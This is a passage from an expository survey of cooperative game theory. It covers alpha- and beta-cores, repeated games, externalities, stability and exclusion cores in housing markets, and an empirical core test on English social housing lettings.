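However, Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis (2025) point out in *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core* that coalitions can object so easily that there is often no strong Nash equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has none. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player always does better by defecting, so both defect in the only Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium isn't strong, because both players would gain if they switched to cooperating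 together. Mutual cooperation is still in the alpha-core and the beta-core, because a player who leaves the agreement can be sure of getting only 1.

### Playing the same game forever

If a game is played only once, it is over before the other player can respond to a defection. Aumann therefore had the players repeat the game forever and judged the result by their long-run average payoffs. He showed that the payoffs of the strong Nash equilibria of this repeated game are exactly the beta-core of the original game.

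Suppose $x$ is in the beta-core. The players can agree on a sequence of plays that gives them $x$ on average. If a coalition $S$ departs from it, the outsiders punish $S$ in every later round. Since $S$ isn't beta-effective for anything that all its members prefer to $x$, the outsiders have a joint strategy to which $S$ has no reply that makes all its members better off than at $x$. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player defects forever. The deviator gets 3 once and then at most 1 per round, so the deviator's long-run average is at most 1.

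Now suppose $x$ isn't in the beta-core, because $S$ is beta-effective for some $y$ that all its members prefer. The definition of equilibrium holds the outsiders' plan fixed, including any threats, so $S$ can work out which lottery the plan prescribes in each round and choose a reply that gives its members at least $y$ on average. Threats therefore can't deter $S$ from deviating, which is why the equilibrium payoffs form the beta-core and not the alpha-core. In Aumann's example, player 3 can't hold both of the others below 0 forever, even though those two have no single lottery that guarantees them 0 each.

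Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, object that this lets a deviating coalition commit to a long-term plan that its members may not want to carry out. They consider three women, only two of whom can share a room. A woman on her own gets a payoff of 1.

| Pair | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Ann and Bella | 3 and 2 |
| Bella and Carol | 3 and 2 |
| Carol and Ann | 3 and 2 |

If they choose only once, both cores are empty, as in the cyclic game. If they choose again every month, they can take turns, so that each pair shares equally often and everybody averages 2. Bella and Carol could stop taking turns and always share with each other, getting 3 and 2, but Carol wouldn't gain. Only one member of each other pair would gain in the same way, so every pair blocks only weakly. The averages of 2 are therefore the only payoffs in the beta-core and, by Aumann's theorem, the only strong equilibrium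 payoffs. The beta-core would be empty if weak blocking were enough to exclude a payoff.

What if Ann and Bella share every month? Bella and Carol would both gain by leaving together forever, so this isn't a strong equilibrium. But Carol would rather live with Ann than with Bella, so she may not keep to that plan. Ali and Liu let a coalition deviate only for the current month, after which its members expect whatever the agreed scheme prescribes. The scheme can respond to Bella's month with Carol by putting Ann and Carol together from then on. If Bella gives weight $\delta$ to the future and $1-\delta$ to the present, she stays with Ann as long as

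$$(1-\delta)\cdot 3+\delta\cdot 1\le 2,$$

which means that $\delta$ must be at least one half. The scheme punishes later deviations in the same way, so the threat is credible.

### Scarf's theorem for the alpha-core

Scarf's *On the Existence of a Cooperative Solution for a General Class* (1970; journal version 1971) gives conditions under which a game in strategic form has a nonempty alpha-core. Each player's strategies must form a convex, compact set in a finite-dimensional space, and payoffs must be continuous and *quasi-concave*, meaning that a mixture of two combinations of strategies is never worse for a player than the worse of the two.

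The proof shows that the game is balanced, so that Scarf's earlier theorem applies. It works like Shapley's argument for markets, except that the players average strategies instead of bundles of goods. Suppose each pair of three players can guarantee its members their payoffs in $x$. If every player averages the strategies they would use in their two pairs, the result is halfway between two other combinations:

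- Players 1 and 2 use their strategies as a pair, and player 3 does what they would do in a pair with player 2.
- Players 1 and 3 use their strategies as a pair, and player 2 does what they would do in a pair with player 3.

Each pair's guarantee holds whatever the outsider does, so player 1 gets at least $x_1$ in both, and therefore also halfway between them. The same is true of players 2 and 3, so the grand coalition can secure $x$.

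With beta-effectiveness, a pair may have no single strategy to average. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis report that Scarf found it easy to construct games with an empty beta-core. The theorem also doesn't apply to the roommates' one-off choice, because no strategy is halfway between choosing Bella and choosing Carol.

A coalition that prepares for every possible strategy of the outsiders may be preparing for responses they couldn't carry out. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis describe three people who each own one unit of a good. Each person's utility is their own consumption minus the larger of the other two's, and a strategy is any amount from 0 to 3. Suppose the agreement gives person 1 nothing and the others 1.5 each, so that person 1 has a utility of $-1.5$. If person 1 left with one unit and the others consumed 3 each, person 1's utility would fall to $-2$. Person 1 therefore stays because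 the others might respond this way, even though they would have only two units between them and couldn't consume 3 each.

If we allow each outsider at most 2 units, which is what a pair owns, person 1 is sure of at least $-1$ and leaves. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis prove that a core based on this kind of restriction is still nonempty under conditions much like Scarf's. We can't restrict outsiders much further. If they may respond only with what they could consume together from their own goods, the core can be empty with three people, as Holly's 1994 example shows.

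### When players care what outsiders do with each other

Players may also care how the outsiders group themselves, even when no one wants to punish anyone. A town on a lake may do better if the other towns cooperate, and a sports team may do better if its rivals' best players are on different teams. To say what a coalition gains by leaving, we then have to guess how the outsiders will regroup, and different guesses can lead to different cores. Lekeas (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, lists several guesses from the literature: the outsiders all split up, all join together, or settle on a solution of the game that remains among them. Lekeas instead lets the coalition assign probabilities to the possible groupings.

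Even the weak core may then be empty when nobody is indifferent between any two outcomes. Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025), in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, give an example with three agents who can form pairs or stay single, and assume that an agent whose partner leaves stays single. The agents' favourite partners form a cycle, as the roommates' do, and every outcome is strongly blocked for the same reason, so the empty core isn't really due to agents caring about outsiders.

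It is to blame in an example from Nicolò, Salmaso and Saulle (2026), in *Rationalizable Behavior in Matching with Externalities*. An employer has one job, and three brothers could fill it. All four rank the possible outcomes strictly:

| | Ranking of who gets the job, best first |
|---|---|
| Oldest brother | nobody, oldest, middle, youngest |
| Middle brother | youngest, middle, oldest, nobody |
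| Youngest brother | oldest, middle, youngest, nobody |
| Employer | oldest, middle, nobody, youngest |

Suppose again that nobody else reacts after a deviation. Then every outcome is strongly blocked. If the oldest has the job, he quits, because he expects it to stay vacant. If the job is vacant, the employer and the middle brother both gain if she hires him. If the middle brother has the job, the employer and the oldest both prefer that she hire the oldest. If the youngest has the job, the employer fires him.

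The oldest brother wrongly assumes that the job would stay vacant if he quit. The employer would never hire the youngest, and the middle brother would rather take the job than see it go to the oldest or to nobody, so the middle brother would get it. The oldest would rather work himself, so if he foresees this, he doesn't quit, and the outcome in which he has the job is stable. Nicolò and colleagues prove that a stable matching always exists when agents rule out implausible reactions step by step in this way and deviate only if they gain under every reaction that remains. Alpha-effectiveness would also keep the oldest at work, but for a worse reason, since he would have to fear that the employer might hire the youngest.

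In a housing market, owners may care who gets their house as well as which house they get, for example when they swap homes for a holiday. Klaus and Meo (2023), in *The core for housing markets with limited externalities*, show that the weak core can then be empty with only three owners and strict preferences. But if all owners care first about the house they get and only then about who gets theirs, even the strong core is nonempty, because it contains the outcome of top trading cycles based on houses alone. To weakly block this outcome, a coalition would have to give each member a house at least as good as before. If every member got the same house as before, their own houses would also go to the same people as before, and nobody would gain. So some member would have to get a better house, which is impossible because the outcome is in the strong core of the ordinary housing market.

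The two cores can still differ, although an indifferent owner must now have both the same house and the same guest as before. With three owners and strict preferences, the cores always coincide. In Klaus and Meo's example with four owners, owner 1 gets 2's house, 2 gets 3's, 3 gets 4's and 4 gets 1's. Owners 1, 2 and 3 could leave out owner 4 and give 1's house to owner 3. Owner 3 prefers 1's house to 4's, and owner 1 prefers having 3 as a guest to having 4. Owner 2 gets 3's house and has owner 1 as a guest either way, so the three owners block only weakly.

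## Does a core outcome last once it is carried out?

A coalition in the housing market can object to an allocation only with the objects its members brought to the market. Once the agents have traded, they own different objects, and agents who had nothing to offer each other before may now be able to trade. A coalition can therefore have an objection to a weak core allocation as soon as the agents carry it out.

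### Trading again

Roth and Postlewaite illustrate the problem with the three-agent market without ties. Agents 1 and 2 swap, which gives the weak core allocation $(b,a,c)$. Agent 1 now owns $b$ but prefers $c$, and agent 3 owns $c$ but prefers $b$, so they swap too and reach $(c,a,b)$. They couldn't have done this at the start, when $b$ belonged to agent 2. Agent 2 keeps $a$ and doesn't need to consent to the second swap.

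Roth and Postlewaite call an allocation *stable* if it is in the weak core of the market in which all agents start out owning what the allocation gives them, regardless of who owned the objects before. Without ties, the stable allocations are exactly the Pareto efficient ones. If a change helps somebody and hurts nobody, everyone whose object changes must gain, and these agents can make the change by trading what they hold. With ties, a stable allocation can be inefficient. When agent 2 was indifferent among all three objects, the original allocation was in the weak core, although a swap would have helped agent 1 or agent 3. The original allocation is also stable, since carrying it out leaves every agent with the same object.

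In the five-agent market without ties, three of the four weak core allocations are stable. The exception is $(b,c,d,a,e)$, where agent 3 holds $d$ and prefers $e$, while agent 5 holds $e$ and prefers $d$. Their swap leads to $(b,c,e,a,d)$, which is outside the strong core, but no further trade occurs. Agents 2, 3 and 5 could have weakly blocked this allocation at the start, when agent 2 owned $b$ and could give it to agent 5. Agent 1 now owns $b$ and won't trade it because he likes it best.

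Carrying out an allocation can thus remove objections as well as create them. In the housing version of the shared-partner game, player 3 can weakly block a swap between players 1 and 2 because player 2 owns $b$. After the swap, player 1 owns $b$, and player 3 has nothing to offer player 1 in return. If the players are instead choosing dance partners, no ownership changes, so player 2 can still leave player 1 for player 3.

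### Prices for what agents now hold

Roth and Postlewaite prove that an allocation is stable exactly when we can price the objects so that no agent could sell their new object and buy one they prefer. A competitive allocation also meets this condition, but its prices must let each agent pay for their new object by selling their original one.

Suppose such prices exist and some coalition could redistribute its members' new objects so that all of them gain. Every member would then get a more expensive object than the one they gave up. This is impossible, because the coalition has only its own objects to share out.

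For the other direction, suppose an allocation is stable. Then some agent holds an object they like at least as well as any other. Otherwise every agent could point to the holder of an object they prefer, and some of these arrows would form a cycle of agents who could all gain by trading. We give that agent's object the highest price and set both aside. By the same argument, one of the remaining agents holds a favourite among the remaining objects, which gets the next highest price, and so on. Any object an agent prefers to their own then belongs to somebody we set aside earlier, so it costs more.

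No prices work for $(b,a,c)$ in the three-agent market. Agent 1 holds $b$ and prefers $c$, so $c$ would have to cost more than $b$, but agent 3 holds $c$ and prefers $b$, so $b$ would also have to cost more than $c$. For $(b,c,e,a,d)$ in the five-agent market, only agent 5, who holds $d$, prefers another object. Making $d$ the cheapest object therefore makes the allocation stable, although it isn't competitive.

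The top trading cycles algorithm always produces a competitive allocation, which is both stable and in the weak core. Every housing market therefore has at least one stable allocation in its weak core, even if ties in preferences leave the strong core empty.

Strong core allocations are stable. If some agents could all gain by trading their new objects while everyone else kept theirs, the grand coalition could have made the same change from the start, since it owned all the objects, so it would weakly block the allocation. The grand coalition would strongly block the allocation only if everybody gained, which is why unstable allocations can be in the weak core.

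Roth and Postlewaite attribute the problem to indivisible goods. In the markets with divisible goods described earlier, if the grand coalition can weakly block an allocation, the members who gain can give small amounts to the others so that everyone gains, which makes the block strong. Every weak core allocation in those markets is therefore stable.

### Do repeated objections lead to the core?

If every trade changes ownership permanently, trade must eventually stop. Each trade makes some agents better off and nobody worse off, so the market can never return to an earlier allocation, and there are only finitely many allocations. Trade can stop only at a stable allocation. Kamijo and Kawasaki (2009), in *Dynamics, Stability, and Foresight in the Shapley-Scarf Housing Market*, also find convergence when the steps are competitive allocations or weak blocks.

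Edgeworth had a different process in mind, which he called recontracting. Agreements are provisional, so agents can still withdraw their original objects and make a better deal elsewhere. *Mistakes in Cooperation* (Serrano and Volij, 2003) models this for the housing market. In each period, a coalition is chosen at random. Its members may redistribute their original objects among themselves if all of them gain. The outsiders then keep their current objects if all of these originally belonged to outsiders. Otherwise, each outsider gets their original object back.

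Every weak core allocation is a resting point of this process, but the process may never reach one. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 rank the objects $c,b,a$, then $a,c,b$, and $b,a,c$, respectively. Their favourites are the same as in the three-agent market above, but now everyone likes both of the other objects better than their own. The agents can go round in circles:

| Current allocation | Next trade | New allocation |
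|---|---|---|
| $(a,c,b)$ | 1 and 2 swap their original objects | $(b,a,c)$ |
| $(b,a,c)$ | 1 and 3 swap their original objects | $(c,b,a)$ |
| $(c,b,a)$ | 2 and 3 swap their original objects | $(a,c,b)$ |

The allocation $(c,a,b)$ would give each agent their favourite object. They never reach it because at each step one of them already has their favourite and would gain nothing from a three-way trade. If the objects had changed hands permanently, one more swap would have led to $(c,a,b)$ from any of the three allocations. From $(a,c,b)$, for example, agent 1 would give $a$ to agent 2 for $c$.

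Serrano and Volij then let agents make mistakes. A coalition member has a small probability $\epsilon$ of agreeing to a trade that brings no gain, and a much smaller probability $\epsilon^\lambda$ of agreeing to one that brings a loss, where $\lambda$ is a whole number. Serrano and Volij call an allocation stochastically stable if it still takes up a positive share of the time in the long run as $\epsilon$ tends to zero.

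If there are no ties and $\lambda$ is greater than $n-2$, only the strong core allocation persists. For any other allocation, some coalition can weakly block it and bring about its own part of the strong core allocation. Reaching the whole strong core allocation requires at most $n-2$ agents to accept a change that leaves them indifferent. No coalition can weakly block the strong core allocation, so someone must accept a loss before the market can leave it. In the cycle above, with $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\lambda=2$, an agent who already has a favourite agrees to the three-way trade one time in a hundred, while an agent accepts a loss only one time in ten thousand.

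The condition on $\lambda$ becomes harder to meet as the market grows, because more agents may have to agree to trades from which they gain nothing. So for a given $\lambda$, other allocations may persist in a large market. If coalitions can move whenever they weakly block, the condition is unnecessary, because agreeing to a trade without gaining is no longer a mistake as long as another member gains.

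When agents are indifferent between objects, the process no longer favours the strong core as clearly. Suppose agent 1 is indifferent between the two agents' objects, and agent 2 prefers agent 1's object to their own. Only the swap is in the strong core, but both the swap and the original allocation persist. Agent 1 gains nothing by agreeing to the swap and loses nothing by calling it off, so the two mistakes are equally likely.

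Even when the strong core contains several allocations, some may not last. Suppose agent 1 is indifferent among three objects, while agents 2 and 3 each like the other two agents' objects equally and their own least. The strong core contains the swap between 2 and 3 and both three-way trades. Only the swap persists, because agent 1 can leave a three-way trade by a single mistake without becoming worse off, after which 2 and 3 swap, while leaving the swap takes at least two such mistakes.

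Serrano and Volij's main example adds a fourth agent to the cycle. Agent 4 owns $d$, which agent 1 likes best and agents 2 and 3 like least, and agent 4 is indifferent among all four objects. The weak core contains five allocations, and four of them give $d$ to agent 1. If agent 4 takes $d$ back, everyone returns to their original object, and agents 1 and 2 can swap and start the cycle again. The cycle therefore persists although none of its allocations is in the weak core, while one weak core allocation, $(d,c,a,b)$, does not persist. (Aumann told Serrano and Volij that the Talmud describes a similar cycle, between a dead man's two widows and the buyer of his estate.)

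These agents look only at the next allocation. Suppose instead that agent 1 is at $(b,a,c)$ in the original three-agent market and thinks one step further. Agent 1 can take $a$ back, which undoes the swap and leaves everyone with their own object. All three then gain by moving to $(c,a,b)$, and agent 1 ends up with $c$ instead of $b$. Van Ravenswaaij's thesis *Myopia, Farsightedness, and Stability in the Housing Matching Model* (2025) proves that without ties, the outcome of top trading cycles is the only allocation that survives strong blocks by agents who look at least two steps ahead. Taking $a$ back is still a risk for agent 1, because agent 2 gets $a$ from either trade and might agree to the same swap again.

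### Stable sets

An objection to an allocation may lead only to another unstable allocation, so von Neumann and Morgenstern looked for sets of allocations instead of single ones. One allocation dominates another if some coalition can use it to block the other. In a *stable set*, no allocation dominates another in the set (*internal stability*), and every allocation outside the set is dominated by one inside it (*external stability*).

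Under strong blocking, a stable set may not exist even with three agents and no ties, as Kawasaki (2022) reports in *Minimal Enforceability and Indirect Domination Relations in the Shapley-Scarf Economy*. The cycle above shows why, since each of its three allocations is dominated only by the next. If $(a,c,b)$ is in a stable set, $(b,a,c)$ can't be, because it dominates $(a,c,b)$. The set must then contain $(c,b,a)$, the only allocation that dominates $(b,a,c)$, but $(a,c,b)$ dominates $(c,b,a)$. Starting with either of the other two allocations leads to the same contradiction, and a stable set can't leave out all three because no other allocation dominates them.

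With weak blocking, the strong core is the only stable set whenever it is nonempty. When it is empty, Wako, Matsumoto and Irisawa found in 2007 that a stable set still exists with up to four agents, but they gave a five-agent example that has no stable set and in which only one agent is indifferent between two objects. In another of their examples, the only stable set contains allocations that give some agent a worse object than the one they started with. Neither problem arises when agents can retrade, so that coalitions block with the objects they currently hold. Kawasaki (2015), in *Roth–Postlewaite stability and von Neumann–Morgenstern stability*, proves that Roth and Postlewaite's stable allocations then form the only stable set. From any other allocation, a series of trades leads to a stable one, and the agents whose objects have changed could make all the changes in a single trade.

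Demuynck, Herings and colleagues (2019), in *The Myopic Stable Set for Social Environments*, propose the *myopic stable set*, which always exists. No coalition gains by moving from an outcome in the set to one outside, and from any outcome outside, some sequence of blocks leads into the set or arbitrarily close to it. The set must also contain no smaller closed set with these two properties. Outcomes inside it may dominate each other, so cycles are allowed. When there are finitely many outcomes, the set is unique and consists of all the outcomes the agents can keep returning to. In the market with the cycle, the myopic stable set under strong blocking consists of the three allocations in the cycle and $(c,a,b)$. With weak blocking and no ties, the myopic stable set of any housing market is its strong core, because the strong core allocation weakly dominates every other and nothing weakly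 dominates it.

Ties can bring inefficient allocations into the myopic stable set even with weak blocking. In an example from Zhang, agents 1 and 3 both want $b$ most and each other's object next, while agent 2, who owns $b$, likes $a$ and $c$ equally. The two possible three-way trades are efficient, and each gives $b$ to either agent 1 or agent 3 and gives the other their second choice. The one who didn't get $b$ can then swap directly with agent 2, which leaves the other with their own object. That is inefficient, so all three trade again, and the cycle repeats. The set contains both three-way trades and both swaps.

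### What records of moves can reveal

Salman and colleagues test whether any preferences would put the final homes of English social housing tenants in the weak core. Such preferences would always exist if every tenant could have their own ranking, because each might like their new home best. The test therefore assumes that tenants of the same type, such as households of similar age and size, rank all the homes the same way, with no ties.

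Suppose four tenants make these moves, as in one of their examples (the types are given names here):

| Tenant | Type | Home before | Home after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pensioner | $b$ | $a$ |
| 2 | pensioner | $d$ | $b$ |
| 3 | young family | $a$ | $c$ |
| 4 | young family | $c$ | $d$ |

A weak core allocation gives nobody a worse home than before, so tenant 1's move implies that pensioners prefer $a$ to $b$. Tenant 2, who got $b$, would therefore rather have $a$. Tenant 4's move implies that young families prefer $d$ to $c$, so tenant 3, who got $c$, would rather have $d$. But tenant 2 started with $d$ and tenant 3 with $a$, so both would have done better by swapping, and no preferences could make these moves a weak core allocation.

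The same moves are compatible with Pareto efficiency, which Salman and colleagues test separately. Tenants 2 and 3 now hold $b$ and $c$, which the owners of $a$ and $d$ may not want. Since there are no ties, an efficient allocation is also stable in Roth and Postlewaite's sense. The efficiency test therefore checks for trades that tenants could still make with their new homes, while the weak core test checks for trades they could have made with their old ones.

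If we know the tenants' preferences, we can easily check whether an allocation is in the weak core. We draw an arrow from each tenant to everyone whose original home they prefer to their own new one. The allocation is in the weak core exactly when the arrows form no cycle, counting an arrow from a tenant to themselves as a cycle.

The hard part is choosing the preferences, because moves reveal only some of each type's comparisons. The test is whether we can fill in the rest so that every type has a consistent ranking and no group could have traded profitably. We can check any proposed answer quickly, but the number of possible answers grows exponentially with the number of open comparisons. Salman and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete by showing that a fast method for it would also solve the maximum independent set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a graph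 with no two connected. A fast general method is therefore unlikely to exist.

The search was still manageable in their data. The 98 types in Leeds had about $10^{1187}$ possible combinations of rankings, but there were only about a million ways to fill in the open comparisons. In 4,591 of 4,622 rejections, no search was needed because the revealed comparisons already contained a contradiction.

The data come from the national register of social housing lettings for April 2021 to March 2022. Salman and colleagues treated each local authority as a separate market. Of 309 authorities, 154 had no suitable lettings of their own and 137 were too small, which left eighteen markets with 2,266 individuals. The register identifies neither tenants nor homes, so it can't show who moved from where. Salman and colleagues used lettings to new tenants in the first half of the year as the starting point,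 and transfers by existing tenants in the second half as the result. They adjusted the totals to match across the two halves. Then they randomly paired lettings from the first half with transfers from the second within each type, 100 times for every market.

They ran the tests with three definitions of a type. The coarsest used only age and household composition, the middle one added economic status and vulnerability, and the finest used seven characteristics. The table gives the number of pairings, out of 100, that were compatible with the weak core in six of the markets:

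| Market | Individuals | Coarsest types | Middle types | Finest types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 273 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| Sheffield | 247 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gateshead | 127 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Dudley | 75 | 0 | 4 | 23 |
| Lambeth | 62 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Derby | 53 | 0 | 64 | 64 |

With the coarsest types, the test rejected every pairing in seventeen of the eighteen markets. With the finest, it accepted every pairing in three markets, some in eight and none in seven. Acceptance can only rise as types get finer, because any preferences that fit the moves with coarse types also fit them with finer ones, and it reaches 100% if every tenant is their own type. The rise therefore doesn't show that tenants with more detailed descriptions trade better.

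The efficiency test sometimes gave a different answer from the weak core test. In Derby, with the middle types, 56 pairings passed the efficiency test and 64 passed the weak core test, so at least eight passed only the weak core test. In Leeds, with the finest types, 94 pairings passed the efficiency test, but at least twelve of them failed the weak core test. Even a pairing that passes both tests may need different preferences to pass each one.

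Salman and colleagues don't treat the results as conclusive about English social housing, because a rejection could mean that a group of tenants missed a profitable trade or that tenants of one type want different things. The moves are also reconstructions, and with the finest types the result in many markets depended on the random pairing. They recommend reporting how often a market passes rather than a single yes or no.

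In 2022, Tai developed a test for the strong core that also doesn't require observing preferences. The strong core is essentially a single allocation for given preferences, so this test is much easier to fail. Suppose two tenants of the same type start with identical homes, but one ends up with a better home. The other could have offered the same starting home to the same trading partners. That tenant would have gained and the partners would have lost nothing, so the allocation can't be in the strong core. It may still be in the weak core, because the partners would not have gained from the switch.

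## Why would a member who gains nothing join a blocking coalition?

The trading partners in Tai's test would have neither gained nor lost by dealing with a different tenant. Using the weak core means assuming that such players never join a blocking coalition, while using the strong core means assuming that they always join if the coalition needs them.

Both assumptions can lead to odd predictions, even when nobody is indifferent between two objects. *Endowments, Exclusion, and Exchange* (Balbuzanov and Kotowski, 2017) describes a king who owns two houses and two peasants who own nothing. All three prefer the same house, and nobody can use more than one. We would expect the king to take the better house and one of the peasants to live in the other. But the king and the homeless peasant can weakly block this outcome by giving the second house to that peasant instead, so the strong core is empty.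 The weak core contains both outcomes we would expect, but also one in which the second house stands empty and both peasants are homeless, because the king gains nothing by letting anyone in.

### Kindness and bribes

Defenders of the strong core usually argue that an indifferent member loses nothing by helping. Zhang replies that the same move may harm somebody outside the coalition. In the market with an indifferent owner, agents 1 and 3 both want $b$, and agent 2, who owns it, likes all three objects equally. Once agents 1 and 2 have agreed to swap, agent 2 can help agent 3 only by taking $b$ away from agent 1. Agent 1 can then ask for the same favour, and agent 2 alternates between the two. Kindness could explain why agent 2 agrees to the first swap, which harms nobody, but not why agent 2 would then change partners.

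In an earlier paper, *Cores in discrete exchange economies with complex endowments*, Zhang (2021) calls this altruism biased and proposes a neutral kind. If some indifferent members can keep what they have without relying on anyone else, they may help the rest of the coalition, but not by giving up objects they own that the current allocation assigns to outsiders. Under this rule, the king could let a peasant into an empty house but couldn't evict one peasant to please the other. In markets without ties, the rule always leaves some efficient allocation unblocked, however many objects each agent owns.

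Another defence is that those who gain could bribe the indifferent member, which would turn the weak block into a strong one. Balbuzanov and Kotowski object that the agent who would lose could pay too. Agent 3 might offer agent 2 something to switch, but agent 1 might offer as much to prevent it. Balbuzanov and Kotowski add in *Economies with Complex Property Rights* that an indifferent agent might even run a money pump, collecting a payment each time the outcome switches between the two allocations.

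If bribes are possible, the model should include them, because they can change the outcome as well as which coalitions block. In the shared-partner game with partial transfers, the rivals raised their bids until player 2 had received everything they could offer. The strong core without transfers was empty, so it did not indicate this outcome. Sometimes bribes are impossible, because the agents own only indivisible objects or because the rules forbid payment, as they do in kidney exchange.

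### The right to evict

Balbuzanov and Kotowski emphasize owners' ability to exclude other people from their objects, whereas the usual definitions emphasize owners' ability to use or trade them. Under their approach, a coalition may block an allocation if all its members gain and everyone who loses was holding something the coalition could take away.

What can a coalition take away? It can obviously evict people from the objects its members own. It can also put pressure on the people who hold those objects, by threatening to evict them unless they evict others from objects of their own. To find everything within a coalition's reach at an allocation $x$, we start with $S_0=S$ and repeatedly add the agents who hold an object owned by somebody already included:

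$$S_{k+1}=S_k\cup\{\,i:\ x_i \text{ belongs to a member of } S_k\,\}.$$

When no more agents can be added, the coalition $S$ *controls* all the objects that the included agents own. It *exclusion-blocks* $x$ if there is an allocation $y$ such that every member of $S$ prefers $y$ to $x$, and every agent who is worse off under $y$ holds under $x$ an object that $S$ controls. The *exclusion core* is the set of allocations that no coalition exclusion-blocks.

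The five-agent market without ties has such a chain. In the allocation $(b,c,e,a,d)$, everyone except agent 5 holds their favourite object. Agent 5 wants $b$, which agent 2 owns and agent 1 holds. Agent 5 owns only $e$, but agent 3 holds $e$ and owns $c$, which agent 2 holds. Agent 5 can therefore threaten to take $e$ back unless agent 3 puts pressure on agent 2. Agent 3 can do this by threatening to take $c$ back unless agent 2 evicts agent 1 from $b$. Once evicted, agent 1 takes back $a$ from agent 4, and the outcome is the strong core allocation $(a,c,e,d,b)$.

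We saw earlier that agents 2, 3 and 5 weakly block $(b,c,e,a,d)$, although only agent 5 gains. Agents 2 and 3 have a reason to cooperate because the chain shows that they would otherwise lose what they have. Zhang explains why this argument always works in housing markets without ties. Indifferent members who trade only among themselves contribute nothing, so the coalition can do without them. Every other indifferent member holds an object that belongs to someone in the coalition, and if we go from each holder to the owner, we eventually reach a member who gains. Balbuzanov and Kotowski use this argument to prove that the exclusion core and the strong core are the same in these markets. We can therefore defend the strong core there without assuming that indifferent members cooperate out of kindness.

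We have to assume that people believe the threats. If agent 3 ignored agent 5's threat and agent 5 took back $e$, the whole trade might collapse, leaving agent 5 with $e$, which is worse than the $d$ they had before.

The exclusion core also gives the expected answer for the king and the peasants. A peasant can move into an empty second house because this harms nobody. But a homeless peasant can't evict the other peasant, and the king has no reason to evict him. More generally, Balbuzanov and Kotowski prove that without ties, the exclusion core is never empty and all its allocations are Pareto efficient, even if some agents own several objects, own none or share ownership. *Serial Top Trading Cycles and the Exclusion Core* (Klaus, Chen and Triêu, 2026) shows that if every object belongs either to one agent or to everyone, some sequence of exclusion blocks leads from any allocation to the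 exclusion core. If every available block has a positive chance of happening at each step, the agents are certain to reach the exclusion core eventually.

Leaving indifferent members out of blocking coalitions is a problem when owners need each other's consent. Suppose two kings own both houses jointly, so neither can evict anyone alone. One king lives in the better house, a peasant lives in the other, and the second king is homeless. The first king gains nothing by helping to evict the peasant, so this outcome is in the exclusion core. Balbuzanov and Kotowski find this outcome implausible and propose a more elaborate model in which either king can expel a peasant but not the other king.

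### Eviction when there are ties

Balbuzanov and Kotowski assume that agents are never indifferent between two objects. Zhang applies their definition to housing markets with ties, including the market with an indifferent owner. There, only three allocations give nobody something worse than their own object:

- No trade, $(a,b,c)$, is not in the exclusion core. Agent 1 can block it with $(b,a,c)$, because agent 2 is just as happy with $a$ and nobody else is affected.
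- In $(b,a,c)$, only agent 3 could gain. Agent 3 owns $c$ and also holds it, so the chain ends there and agent 3 can't evict agent 1.
- In $(a,c,b)$, agent 1 can't evict agent 3, for the same reason.

Both swaps therefore survive, although the strong core is empty. This result depends on treating agent 2's indifference in two ways. Agent 2, who owns $b$ and gains nothing by giving it up, accepts a swap that harms nobody but won't break up a swap to help someone else. That seems a reasonable description of how many people behave, but it is still an assumption.

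The exclusion core can also be empty. In the earlier market whose myopic stable set contains inefficient allocations, agents 1 and 3 both want $b$ most and each other's object next, and agent 2, who owns $b$, likes $a$ and $c$ equally. The only efficient allocations are the two three-way trades, $(b,c,a)$ and $(c,a,b)$. When all three trade in one cycle, each of them controls every object. In $(b,c,a)$, agent 2 holds $c$, which agent 3 owns, so agent 3 can make agent 2 evict agent 1 from $b$. This leads to $(c,a,b)$, where agent 2 holds $a$, which agent 1 owns, so agent 1 can make agent 2 evict agent 3 from $b$. In every other allocation, someone could gain without anyone losing, so someone can block it.

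Ties cause another problem in the housing version of the shared-partner game, where $a$ and $c$ are equally good for everyone. The allocations $(b,a,c)$ and $(b,c,a)$ give all three players the same payoffs, but only $(b,a,c)$ is in the exclusion core. In $(b,c,a)$, player 2 holds player 3's object, so player 3 can evict player 1 from $b$. Unlike the weak and strong cores, the exclusion core therefore can't be worked out from the sets $V(S)$ alone, because it also depends on who holds whose object.

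The exclusion core of this game is at least not empty. Zhang proves that if ties arise only between identical copies of an object, the exclusion core consists of exactly the outcomes that top trading cycles can produce across all ways of breaking the ties.

### Zhang's two modified cores

Zhang attributes the empty exclusion core to a threat that should have no force. In $(b,c,a)$, agent 3 threatens to take $c$ from agent 2, but agent 2 likes $a$, which belongs to agent 1, just as much. Zhang therefore changes the definition of control. A coalition can put pressure on an outsider only if it controls every object that the outsider likes as much as the one they hold.

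This change alone would wrongly rule out some threats. Suppose agents 1 and 3 rank the objects $b,c,a$, and agent 2 likes $a$ and $b$ equally and $c$ less. Agents 1 and 2 should swap, but suppose the allocation is $(c,a,b)$. If agent 1 takes $a$ back from agent 2, agent 2 will reclaim $b$ from agent 3. Agent 1 can therefore cause agent 3 to lose $b$, but doesn't control $b$ under the new definition because agent 2 can fall back on it.

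Zhang therefore lets indifferent agents join a coalition on one condition, that the coalition owns every object they like as much as the one they hold. They then can't find anything as good outside the coalition. Agents 1 and 2 own both $a$ and $b$, so they meet the condition and can block $(c,a,b)$ by swapping. (The condition explains why agent 3 loses $b$, but not why agent 2 would then pass it on to agent 1 in return for $a$. A little goodwill still seems necessary.)

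Zhang uses the condition to define two new cores. In the *rectified strong core*, a coalition blocks as in the strong core, by redistributing its own objects, but must also meet the condition. In the *rectified exclusion core*, a coalition blocks if

- at least one member gains and none loses,
- every outsider who loses holds an object that the coalition controls in the new sense, and
- the coalition meets the condition for its indifferent members.

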